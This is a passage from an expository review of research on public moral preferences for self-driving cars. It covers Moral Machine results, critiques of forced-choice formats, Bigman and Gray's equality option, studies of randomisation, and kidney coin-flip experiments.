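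Political scientists have argued over this property of the AMCE. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that the measure can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters ranking four candidates:

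| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But when each candidate runs against each of the others, the two men get 14 votes and the two women 16, which gives an AMCE of −1/15 for being male. Voters 1 to 3 care mostly about party, so their preference for men affects their vote only when both candidates are from the same party. Voters 4 and 5 care mostly about sex and vote for the woman whenever she faces a man. The Republican woman beats the Democratic man by five votes to none, because three voters choose her for her party and two for her sex. The AMCE combines the direction of voters' preferences with their intensity.

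Defenders of the AMCE reply that it was always meant to measure the average difference a feature makes to a candidate's share of the vote, and that it does so correctly. Imai thinks the claims on both sides are true and that the dispute is about which quantity suits a given study. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the AMCE is unsuited to describing preferences at all, because it mixes them with effects of how the options are composed. He proposes a different measure for that purpose.

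The Moral Machine's counterpart of a vote share is the proportion of visitors who would side with the car's decision in a randomly drawn dilemma. A manufacturer worried about public anger could use that number if the dilemmas resembled real accidents, but they don't. Imai warns against giving every combination of features equal weight without a justification. Awad and colleagues faced this problem with pedestrian signals. The site showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, and they reweighted the answers equally because the original mix did not reflect reality, but equal weights don't reflect it either. In any case, the statement that people value sparing the lawful is about what people prefer, so the objections of Abramson and colleagues and of Ganter apply to it.

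Results also vary with the answer format. Awad and colleagues used forced choices, although their statistical framework also works with ratings of each option. According to Treger (2025), in *Changing the lens*, conjoint results depend on which of the two formats researchers analyze and which quantity they estimate, yet many studies report only forced choices.

### The nine effects in order

Awad and colleagues found that visitors leaned one way on all nine factors. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

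| | Spared more often | Spared less often | What the analysis compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | Pets | Equal numbers of people and of dogs or cats |
| 2 | More characters | Fewer characters | The same group with and without extra members |
| 3 | The young | The elderly | Younger and older groups matched by sex |
| 4 | Lawful pedestrians | Unlawful pedestrians | Two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on red |
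| 5 | Higher status | Lower status | Executives and homeless people |
| 6 | The fit | The large | Groups of higher and lower fitness, matched by sex |
| 7 | Females | Males | The same roles with the sexes reversed |
| 8 | Pedestrians | Passengers | Crossings without signals |
| 9 | Whoever is spared if the car stays on course | Whoever is spared if it swerves | All dilemmas |

The effects differ greatly in size. The preference for staying on course has an AMCE of 0.06, a split of 53 to 47. Awad and colleagues consider this preference and the one for sparing pedestrians too weak to matter much for policy. They describe the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics.

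The top result, a general preference for humans over animals, did not extend to every human. In the completely random dilemmas, Awad and colleagues looked at cases where one side had a single character, and estimated how the chance of survival changed when that character was not an ordinary adult. The chance was 0.15 higher for a girl and 0.16 lower for a cat, and the criminal ranked below the dog. The cat's disadvantage is also far smaller than the species effect in the table, where the estimates for most countries lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A likely reason is that a single character in a random dilemma often faces a larger group and is sacrificed regardless of its type. The measured strength of a preference therefore depends on the comparison used.

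Several checks support the results within their limited scope. Emotion researchers had learned that repeated trials can teach people the expected answers, but when Awad and colleagues estimated all nine effects separately for each dilemma in a session, from the first to the thirteenth, the estimates hardly changed. It also made little difference whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right, whether people used a computer or a phone, or whether the analysis included only each visitor's first complete session.

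One check did find a difference, with larger effects when visitors had opened the written description of a dilemma. Awad and colleagues infer that some visitors misread the pictures and that the published effects may be too small. The description may have helped people understand the dilemma, but it also labels the characters with words such as "homeless person", which may have drawn attention to the difference under study. People who open descriptions may also already be more careful. None of these checks included a third answer, so they cannot show how much of an effect comes from having only two.

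Awad and colleagues also divided the survey-takers by age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. All nine effects went in the same direction in every subgroup, and none of these characteristics changed an effect by as much as 0.1. Both men and women favored female characters, for instance, though women did so more strongly. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one type of visitor. It is weaker evidence of a shared value, because each subgroup's figure is an average that could differ from what most of its members preferred, and every subgroup used the same two buttons.

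### Three clusters of countries

To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects for each. They converted every effect into a standard score, which expresses how far a country lies above or below the international average, and had an algorithm merge the most similar countries step by step. At the top of the resulting tree were three clusters:

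- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and several territories with French ties.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries had a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and the fit. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people obeying the law were about equally strong in all three clusters.

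Standard scores emphasize disagreement between countries. On the original scale, the age effect ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that visitors in every country favored the younger group, sparing it about 70 percent of the time in some countries and about 80 percent in others. Standardizing also gives all nine factors equal weight, so a gap of a few hundredths in the preference for staying on course can separate two countries as much as a gap of a tenth or more in the preference for sparing humans.

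Awad and colleagues compared the tree with an established map that groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. They cut the tree into nine clusters to match the map's nine cultural groups. When each cluster could represent only one group, 54 percent of the countries fell in the same group as on the map, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. Some of the clusters are still odd, with one combining the United States, Britain and Canada with Vietnam and Tunisia, and another putting Brazil with Russia and Poland.

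Respondents' choices correlated with several features of their countries. Those from individualistic countries were more inclined to spare larger groups and younger people. Those from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, though the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians was only 3.4 percentage points stronger for each standard deviation increase in the rule of law. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. The preference for sparing female characters appeared in nearly all countries and was stronger where women's health and survival were better. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their answers (rank correlation 0.49).

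Awad and colleagues treat these correlations as a sign that the answers are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The correlations do rule out pure noise, because random clicking would not track a country's institutions, but they could partly reflect who took part. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues suggest that wealthier people are overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries. That would produce the link between inequality and status even if the general public there felt no differently from people elsewhere. The correlations also cannot reveal a bias that the format introduces equally in all countries. If the two-option format raised every country's support for sparing the young by fifteen points, the ranking of countries and every correlation based on it would stay the same.

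Awad and colleagues (2018) are more cautious about universality than their paper's reputation suggests. They say that even the strongest preferences varied substantially between cultures, that the split between individualistic and collectivistic countries may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics, and that the world might never reach full agreement. But they also say that broad regions showed "relative agreement", so the search for consensus is "not doomed from the start".

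### The trolley survey in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues make a stronger claim of a universal in their 2020 paper, which uses data from another part of the same website. Visitors to its "Classic" mode answered the three boxcar dilemmas (Switch, Loop, and Footbridge, which requires a push) in random order. The researchers analyzed answers from 70,000 people who completed all three, in 42 countries with at least 200 such participants each.

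Averaged over countries, 81 percent chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Awad and colleagues call this pattern universal and think basic cognitive processes are a more likely source than cultural norms.

The gap between Switch and Loop was small and similar across the countries with larger samples, as one would expect if chance had caused most of the variation among countries with smaller samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was larger and varied more among countries with large samples, which suggests that culture influences how people judge the push.

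Acceptance of the sacrifice varied considerably between countries. Earlier studies had often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Easterners reject the sacrifice more often. The survey found the same difference, but the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones. Comparing them therefore exaggerates the difference between East and West.

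Awad and colleagues link countries' acceptance of the sacrifice to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the countries with data, the two correlated at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. To explain this, they cite experiments in which people who endorsed the sacrifice seemed less trustworthy. Where friends are hard to replace, seeming untrustworthy does more harm, so people may avoid holding or expressing that opinion. But those experiments took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, while the trend comes mostly from the Asian countries, where the estimates are imprecise. For Loop, the confidence interval of the Asian correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.98.

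This sample was also skewed. Among the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32 and 73 percent had been to college. On average they were fairly secular and left-leaning. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the skew may help explain why as many as 51 percent accepted the push in Footbridge, though they cite evidence that acceptance has been rising from one generation to the next.

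### Why an order is more robust than a level

Suppose some participants have no settled view and must break the tie somehow. Let *u* be the share who are undecided, *q* the share of those who click the picture in which the man acts, and *a* the share of decided people who accept the sacrifice. The survey then records:

observed acceptance = (1 − *u*)*a* + *uq*

If *u* and *q* are the same in all three scenarios, the undecided add the same amount to each figure. They shrink the gaps between scenarios but cannot reverse the order. The level is far less secure. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that 20 percent of participants were undecided:

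| Percentage accepting the sacrifice | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, as observed | 81 | 72 | 51 |
| Decided participants, if the undecided clicked at random | 89 | 78 | 51 |
| Decided participants, if the undecided all chose to act | 76 | 65 | 39 |

Either a bare majority of people with a view accept the push or a clear majority reject it, depending on which option the undecided chose. Switch still ranks first and Footbridge last. The Hadza experiment with matched and unmatched faces was informative by the same logic, because people did the same task in both conditions and only the faces changed.

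Artifacts that affect one scenario more than another can still change the order. Many people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen, so Loop may have more undecided participants. Suppose that 85 percent of decided participants accepted the sacrifice in both Switch and Loop, and that undecided participants clicked at random. The survey would still report 81 percent acceptance for Switch and 72 percent for Loop if 11 percent of participants were undecided about Switch and 37 percent about Loop. The gap would then come entirely from greater uncertainty about Loop. Footbridge is harder to explain this way, because 97 percent of participants would have to be undecided to bring acceptance down from 85 to 51 percent.

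Participants also saw all three scenarios in a row, and some may have varied their answers because they noticed the contrast. Comparing only each participant's first answer would rule this out. Concern for reputation could also affect the answers, since saying you would push a man off a bridge probably looks worse than saying you would flip a switch. The ranking of the scenarios would then be real and widespread, but it would partly reflect what people are willing to say.

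The Moral Machine's headline results have less of this protection because they are levels. The finding that people prefer to spare the young is based on the younger group being spared in 74.5 percent of the age dilemmas, and any tie-breaking directly affects that figure. If 30 percent of decisions came from visitors who had no view and clicked at random, the other visitors spared the young 85 percent of the time. If those 30 percent instead all spared the young because age was the visible difference, the figure for the others was only 64 percent. Telling these cases apart requires different answer options, such as the equality option that the psychologists Bigman and Gray later added.

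## Experiments that let respondents refuse the choice

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added an equality option to questions about eight of the Moral Machine's nine factors. Others have since replaced that option with more specific rules, such as choosing at random, and have let people flip a coin to decide who gets a donated kidney.

### Three studies with an equality option

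For their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a written survey. In the first, participants chose between two ways to program self-driving cars, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The second version added the answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. Excluding 647 people who failed attention checks left 1,129 participants in the first version and 1,223 in the second.

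When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent asked for equal treatment when they could. The results for age, which Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplementary tables, changed almost as much. Support for saving children fell from 96.1 to 22.2 percent, while 77.3 percent chose equality and 0.5 percent saved the elderly. Equality was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. On the eighth, about the number of lives, 60.0 percent still wanted the car to save more people, down from 99.6 percent in the two-option version.

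One attention check asked participants whether they had been able to choose equal treatment. People who had chosen it would easily remember, so the check probably removed more of those who had not. But this cannot account for the result. If about 22 percent of each group failed the checks, and everyone excluded from the second group would have rejected equality, 77 percent of people would still have chosen it on the question about sex and 61 percent on the question about age.

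A more serious problem is that the equality option was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die if they picked it. In a second study, 843 Americans from an online panel therefore saw a different third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). A smaller majority (61.1 percent) wanted it to ignore age, and 53.1 percent wanted it to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

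Support for saving more lives rose to 81.6 percent with the new wording, and only 17.9 percent wanted the car to ignore numbers. The original option may have confused people. Someone who believes every life counts equally has good reason to save five people rather than one, but might also agree that a car should treat the lives of the many and the few "equally".

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car would decide only by structural features of the accident, such as how many people are in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other would also consider personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. Bigman and Gray take this as further evidence that people want cars to ignore personal features, but the question was a forced choice, with no way to reject both cars. It also combined several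 personal features in one option. In the second study, 38.8 percent of participants wanted to save the young, but only 10.1 percent in the third chose the car that considers age. Many people who would favor children probably rejected that car because it would also favor women or the rich. The result is good evidence that people oppose considering all these features together, but it doesn't show what they think about age alone.

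### What a two-option majority contains

Suppose a share *p* of people prefer option A, and a share *e* would choose equal treatment if they could. If the second group must pick A or B, a fraction *t* of them pick A. The two-option survey then reports:

share choosing A = *p* + *e* · *t*

Everyone else prefers B. A survey with an equality option measures *p* and *e* separately, while a forced choice gives only the total. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to the two versions, so *p* and *e* should have been nearly the same in both groups, and the two sets of results can be combined to find *t*.

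In the question about sex, 97.9 percent chose equality, which leaves at most 2.1 percent who could have preferred to save women. So at least 85.6 of the 87.7 points in the two-option version came from people who would have chosen equal treatment. The same calculation for the other questions gives:

| | Two-option majority | Same answer when equality was available | Chose equality | Share of equality-choosers who would have joined the majority (*t*) |
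|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save women | 87.7% | At most 2.1% | 97.9% | 87–90% |
| Save children | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 96% |
| Save more people | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% | Nearly 100% |

If people who want equal treatment chose at random when forced to, *t* would be 50 percent. The two-option survey would have found about 61 percent for saving children and an almost even split between saving men and saving women. The actual figures were much higher because nearly all of these people chose the same option.

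Respondents who choose equal treatment when it is offered, but save children when forced to choose, may have had no preference between the two groups and broken the tie by the one difference the question mentions. Or they may have ranked equal treatment first, saving children second and saving the elderly last. In that case, the forced choice correctly records that they would rather save children than the elderly, but not that they would prefer to treat both groups equally.

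Bigman and Gray's data are compatible with both explanations. If people were following a cue, most of the 96.1 percent is an artifact of the format. If they had a ranking, the figure accurately reflects whom they think a car should save if it has to consider age, but not whether they think it should consider age at all. Manufacturers can build a car that ignores age or never detects it, so people's first preference is achievable.

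The calculation also assumes that adding an option leaves people's views of the other two unchanged. Participants who see an equality option may infer that equal treatment is the respectable answer, or think of a principle they would not otherwise have considered. The 85.6 points would still measure how much the format changed the result, but would not show that all those people wanted equality before they read the option.

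The figure also cannot be applied to the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray's two-option results point in the same direction as the website's but show larger effects, although Bigman and Gray say the two closely match. Website visitors spared the female group in 56 percent of the relevant dilemmas (an AMCE of 0.12), compared with 87.7 percent in the written survey. For age, the figures are 74.5 and 96.1 percent. Moral Machine visitors with no preference about sex could choose by the traffic signal or by whether the car had to swerve. Respondents to the written survey could choose only by sex, so the forced-choice format could have a much larger effect on their answers.

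Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the website made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think the same caution applies to sex, age and class. The example shows that people's answers can reveal a real and widespread tendency that they would not endorse as a rule.

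### The reply from the Moral Machine's creators

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that how researchers measure preferences can change the result. They accepted that Moral Machine visitors could not explicitly ask for equality, but gave several reasons to doubt that the website had misrepresented them.

Their first objection is that the third option left out the word "kill". They suggest it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They also point out that when Bigman and Gray changed the wording, the share of people choosing equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions. This is a strong objection to the exact percentages in the first study, although some of the drop may have come from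 the second study's different kind of sample. It gives much less support to the claim that people have a preference about sex, because the share choosing equality there fell by only about five points, and more than nine in ten people still chose it.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Each dilemma involved at least two features, so these visitors could always have decided by another one. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero and age would have come last among the nine factors. A determined egalitarian could have done this, but only by adopting a rule and sticking to it while looking at pictures in which age was the most obvious difference. The team's own evidence on social status, described below, suggests that many visitors did not manage it.

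That evidence comes from a part of the website that the 2018 paper left out. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could place it in the middle to treat the two equally. The analysis covers 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99 percent of those who saw the page.

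Four preferences were strong both in the dilemmas and on the sliders: sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. Equality was the most common slider position for the four factors with weak effects (sex, fitness, swerving, and whether the people in danger were pedestrians or passengers), but for none of the four strong preferences. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. Visitors favored people of higher status in the dilemmas, with an AMCE of 0.35, but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues say the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

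This is hard to reconcile with their argument about blindness. If people who wanted status to be ignored had ignored it in the dilemmas, its measured effect would not have been so large. The slider data therefore confirm Bigman and Gray's main point, at least for status.

The sliders are also a weaker test than a separate survey with an equality option. Visitors reached them only after making thirteen forced choices, and each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on those choices. For someone who had spared mostly young characters, the age slider started near the baby. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict their earlier answers, though they note that many did move the age slider toward the middle, which left a somewhat weaker preference for the young. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at people who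 had moved each slider. But those people had also seen the starting position, so the restriction does not remove its influence.

Still, the starting positions cannot have fully determined the final ones, because the status slider ended up in the middle despite starting from choices that favored higher status. Visitors could reject age as a factor in the same way, but did so less. This suggests that a preference for the young exists among Moral Machine users and survives some reconsideration. The sliders do not show how common that preference would have been if the site had offered equality from the start.

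Awad and colleagues also caution that people may choose equality because it sounds like the right thing to say. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, provide some indirect support. Participants in several countries gave one to five stars to a driver who had already decided which people to hit. They rated the same decisions about equally whether the driver was human or an AI, but they were more negative about AI when asked directly for their opinion on letting drivers make ethical decisions. By also asking some participants to separate their own opinion from society's, the researchers found that the others gave weight to what they thought society wanted.

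Bigman and Gray's questions are direct in this sense, so their participants may also have considered society's views. But Caro-Burnett and Kaneko did not study equality options, and it isn't clear that considering those views would be a mistake here. A rule for every car affects other people, and someone could reasonably answer differently about that rule than about a single accident.

### Impartiality still needs a decision rule

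Even if everyone who chooses equality is sincere, the car still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) describes several rules compatible with impartiality.

Suppose a car is heading toward a woman and could swerve into a man. If the rule is to stay on course, the car kills the woman. The decision is impartial because her sex played no part in it, but she did not have the same chance of survival as the man. A random choice would give them equal chances. Cars could also alternate, hitting the person ahead in one such accident and the person to the side in the next.

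A rule that works in one accident can be terrible in another. In another example from the same paper, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would save the mother and kill the child, and swerving right would do the reverse. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing at random among all three paths would also kill both one time in three. The sensible impartial policy combines two rules, first excluding the path that kills both and then choosing at random between the other two.

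To test which rules people want, the researchers gave 102 participants three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times. Participants could always choose to kill either person, and the third option was inaction, alternation or random choice. Everyone answered all nine questions in random order.

Participants chose the impartial option 68 percent of the time overall. The rate was 76 percent when that option was inaction, 67 percent when it was random choice, and 61 percent when it was alternation. Someone who cared only about impartiality would have no reason to accept one of these rules and reject another, so at least some participants must have cared about the rule itself. Those who chose inaction may simply have thought that a car should stay in its lane. A study by Meder and colleagues, described in Lab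 Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, also found a general preference for staying in the lane, even when this would not minimize expected harm.

The differences between the dilemmas were larger. Participants chose an impartial rule 90 percent of the time when the victims differed in sex, 74 percent when they differed in status, and only 41 percent when they differed in age. The table compares these results with Bigman and Gray's:

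| Third option offered | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, alternate or choose at random | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The result for sex hardly depends on how researchers phrase the third option. In the 2025 study, the alternation option spelled out both killings. For example, it had the car alternate between running over the doctor, "killing the doctor", and running over the homeless person, "killing the homeless person". Most people still preferred this kind of option when the victims differed in sex or status, which answers most of the objection about wording.

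The answer about age depends heavily on the third option. Fewer people chose this option as its wording moved from a general commitment to equality towards a specific description of what the car would do. Some people may like the idea of ignoring age until they imagine a car hitting a child because a random number came up. The samples also differ, and the 41 percent comes from only 102 participants, so it could be about ten points too high or too low. The 2025 study by Paulo and colleagues is therefore good evidence that no single percentage can represent what people think about age, but not strong evidence that most people want to save the young.

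### Leaving the decision to chance

De Freitas and Cikara (2021) studied random choice by measuring moral outrage instead of asking people to pick a victim. Participants were more outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular social group than by cars that choose at random, even when the group was not one they favored. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness to the options in a forced choice. Paulo and colleagues, who discuss this work, suggest instead that people accept a random choice because it is impartial, not because they like randomness in itself. Inaction was more popular in their own study, which fits this explanation.

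*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would leave a choice to chance even when one option clearly does less harm. Students in a German laboratory first earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. A student acting as decider could then cancel one person's earnings, cancel two other people's earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. The losses were real for 50 deciders and hypothetical for another 52.

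In the hypothetical version, 56 percent took the money from one person and 35 percent let the computer choose. With real money, the figures were 48 and 46 percent. Bodenschatz and colleagues say that randomizing was especially appealing when the losses were real, but with about 50 deciders in each version, this difference could easily be chance. Still, the experiment shows that a substantial minority will randomize when other people's money is at stake, despite a 50 percent risk of harming two people instead of one.

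The deciders may have wanted to avoid responsibility, but the instructions said they would learn who had lost money. In a second study, 72 other students divided 100 points among the three decisions according to how moral they thought each was. Half gave the most points to randomizing, and 46 percent gave the most to taking money from a single person. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that people randomized for moral reasons and not to avoid deciding. The ratings make that plausible, but they came from different students, who could have approved of randomizing for moral reasons even if the deciders did it to escape a difficult decision.

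The researchers then presented life-and-death cases to Americans online. When a car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 68 percent of 389 participants had it kill the one and 31 percent had it choose at random. A majority wanted to save more people, as in Bigman and Gray's studies, but a forced choice would probably have made participants look nearly unanimous.

The result was different in a hospital case, where an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two patients. One was 50 years old with a 75 percent chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85 percent chance. Of 372 participants, 51 percent wanted the algorithm to choose at random, 32 percent saved the older patient and 17 percent saved the younger. Among those who picked a patient, about two-thirds favored the one more likely to survive. A survey with only those two options might have made that look like the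 public's view, even though about half the participants preferred a random choice.

People may also distinguish the policy they prefer from the one they consider fairest. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but they judged random decisions the most just and morally right. An option may therefore attract a different number of people when it is labeled "equal" or "fair" than when the question asks which system they would want.

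### Kidneys and coin flips

The format problem also arises outside traffic accidents. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked Americans which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Sixty people had to choose a patient in each of fifteen cases, while another 62 could also flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later used the task to test language models.

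In each case, the same patient received more votes than the other in both groups. Participants without a coin chose this patient in 751 of 900 decisions, or 83 percent. Participants with a coin did so in 581 of 930, or 62 percent. Those with a coin chose the other patient 74 times and flipped the coin 275 times.

Ignoring the coin flips does not make the two surveys agree. It raises the more popular patient's share to 89 percent, compared with 83 percent in the survey without a coin-flip option. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient, as if people flipped only when they saw no difference, gives 77 percent. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but they pooled the votes even though fifteen answers from one person are not fully independent.

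In terms of the earlier equation, *p* is 0.62, *e* is 0.30 and the two-option share is 0.83, so *t* is about 0.71. People who would have flipped a coin leaned toward the more popular patient, but less strongly than people who were willing to decide. McElfresh and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce this. An undecided person who must choose either follows the leaning that guides their decided answers, with probability *q*, or picks a patient at random. If a share *s* of decided answers favor the more popular patient, then:

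*t* = *q* · *s* + (1 − *q*)/2

With *s* at 0.89 and *t* at 0.71, *q* is about 0.54, so on average undecided people would have followed a leaning about half the time and guessed the rest of the time. This estimate is rough because *s* and *t* varied a great deal between cases. In one case, 54 of 60 people chose the same patient when they had to pick one, but 35 of 62 flipped the coin when that was an option.

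In one example, two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drinks less, but most participants who could flip a coin instead did so. The forced choices therefore don't show that people think one drink a week should decide who lives.

However, people do not flip a coin only when the patients are similar. In a larger study with 132 people in each group, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of when a person would flip: when the patients seem almost equally deserving, when both seem very deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect. The researchers fitted a mathematical version of each explanation to every participant's answers. The idea that people flip when the patients seem almost equally deserving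 fitted more participants than the other explanations did. But many participants' answers better matched the idea that both patients were very deserving, and some people even seemed to flip when the difference between the patients was large.

In the larger study, participants generally favored younger patients, those who drank less and those with more dependents, whether or not they could flip a coin. The option to flip a coin changed how often people were willing to act on these preferences, but it did not reverse them.

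### How far the comparison with emotion research goes

Wagner's experiment with neutral faces is the closest parallel to the question about men and women. There, an apparent consensus on contempt also almost disappeared once participants could answer "none of these". But an emotion task can help people reach the predicted answer without recognizing the emotion, whereas the Moral Machine's format records people who are indifferent, or who want equal treatment, as favoring one of the groups.

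The correction for guessing used with emotion tasks fails for Bigman and Gray's question about sex. It would lower the share choosing to save women from 87.7 percent to about 75 percent, yet no more than 2.1 percent chose to save women when equality was an option. The correction assumes that people without a preference split their answers evenly, but nearly nine in ten of them chose women when forced to choose.

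An equality option also differs from "none of these". Someone who wants a car to ignore age has taken a moral position that other people can dispute, while someone who says that no emotion word fits a face has only rejected the list. Wagner had good reason to think "none" was the better answer, since the faces were neutral. Researchers can ask whether the equality option represents people's views better, but they have no comparable way to check whether it brings people closer to the truth about who should live.

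In both fields, some agreement remained when respondents could refuse the choice. Frank and Stennett's participants still matched faces to the predicted emotions more often than chance when they could answer "none". In Bigman and Gray's first study, 22.2 percent of respondents still favored children, while 0.5 percent favored older people. But the extra option changed how many people expressed a preference, and a claim of universal values depends on that number as well as on which group they preferred.

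A third option can also create artifacts, because it may attract people who want to avoid an unpleasant decision or who think it is the answer the researchers approve of. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 17.9 percent wanted the car to ignore how many people it would kill. Some of them may have agreed with Taurek that numbers should not decide such cases, and others may have picked the option that sounded fair without considering what it implied, but the percentages do not separate these groups.

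Researchers could learn more by asking participants who choose equality which group they would save if the car were unable to treat both alike, and whether they would mind if it saved the other. They could then distinguish people who want equality first and children second from people who don't care which group the car saves. Researchers could also give different participants favorable, neutral and unfavorable descriptions of the same impartial rule. The wording would matter little if support stayed as steady as it has for ignoring sex, but researchers would need to report the whole range of results if support varied as much as it has for age.

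## Laboratory studies in many countries and fieldwork in small societies

Bigman and Gray offered their equality option only to Americans and Britons, and only people who visited its website took part in the Moral Machine. Other researchers have presented trolley dilemmas to people in university laboratories in dozens of countries and in villages in Indonesia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Some replaced the two options with a rating scale, and some recorded what people said about their answers.

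### A rating scale in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated a 2009 American experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues. They collected data through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that work on joint projects. The American experiment had separated the two features that distinguish Footbridge from Switch: personal force (the agent kills with his own physical effort) and intention (the death is the means of saving the five).

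The 140 laboratories recruited participants mostly through university participant pools and online platforms. Of the 41,090 people who began the survey, 27,502 finished it. Their average age was 26, and about two-thirds were women. The laboratories translated the survey into the language of their participant pool and checked each version by translating it back. The table of participants lists no countries in Africa, although Bago and colleagues say the countries come from all inhabited continents.

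In the main comparison, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and a sixth workman with a heavy backpack is standing on a footbridge over the track. A bystander can push him off with a pole in one version, or hit a switch that opens a trap door under him in the other. The workman's body stops the trolley in both, so the versions differ in personal force but not in intention.

Participants first answered yes or no to whether Joe's action was morally acceptable. They then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) and typed a reason. They were told to judge the action, not to predict what they or Joe would do. They then faced a second dilemma with the same structure, in which a man in a speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by losing his passenger.

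Each person saw only one trolley scenario, so nobody could adjust an answer after seeing another version, as visitors to the 42-country web survey could. Bago and colleagues analyzed only the ratings, where an undecided person could choose 5, so their results are unlikely to come from undecided people having to pick one of two options. However, the yes-or-no question came first and may have pushed some undecided people towards one end of the scale. Comparing the two sets of answers would have shown how much the format mattered, but the planned analysis left out the yes-or-no answers.

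### Who remained in the analysis

The main analysis excluded about four in five participants. Just over half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind. Others reported technical problems, had a different native language or said the material still confused them. Bago and colleagues grouped the countries into the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters from the Moral Machine, and confusion was about twice as common in the Eastern cluster (19.4 percent) as in the Western one (9.4 percent).

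Participants also had to pick out the trolley scenario they had just read from six descriptions. The published counts imply that 37 percent chose the wrong one (47 percent in the Eastern cluster and 34 percent in the Western cluster). Some of the descriptions are very similar, so many of these people had probably understood that one man would die in place of five, but they got wrong the details that the experiment was about.

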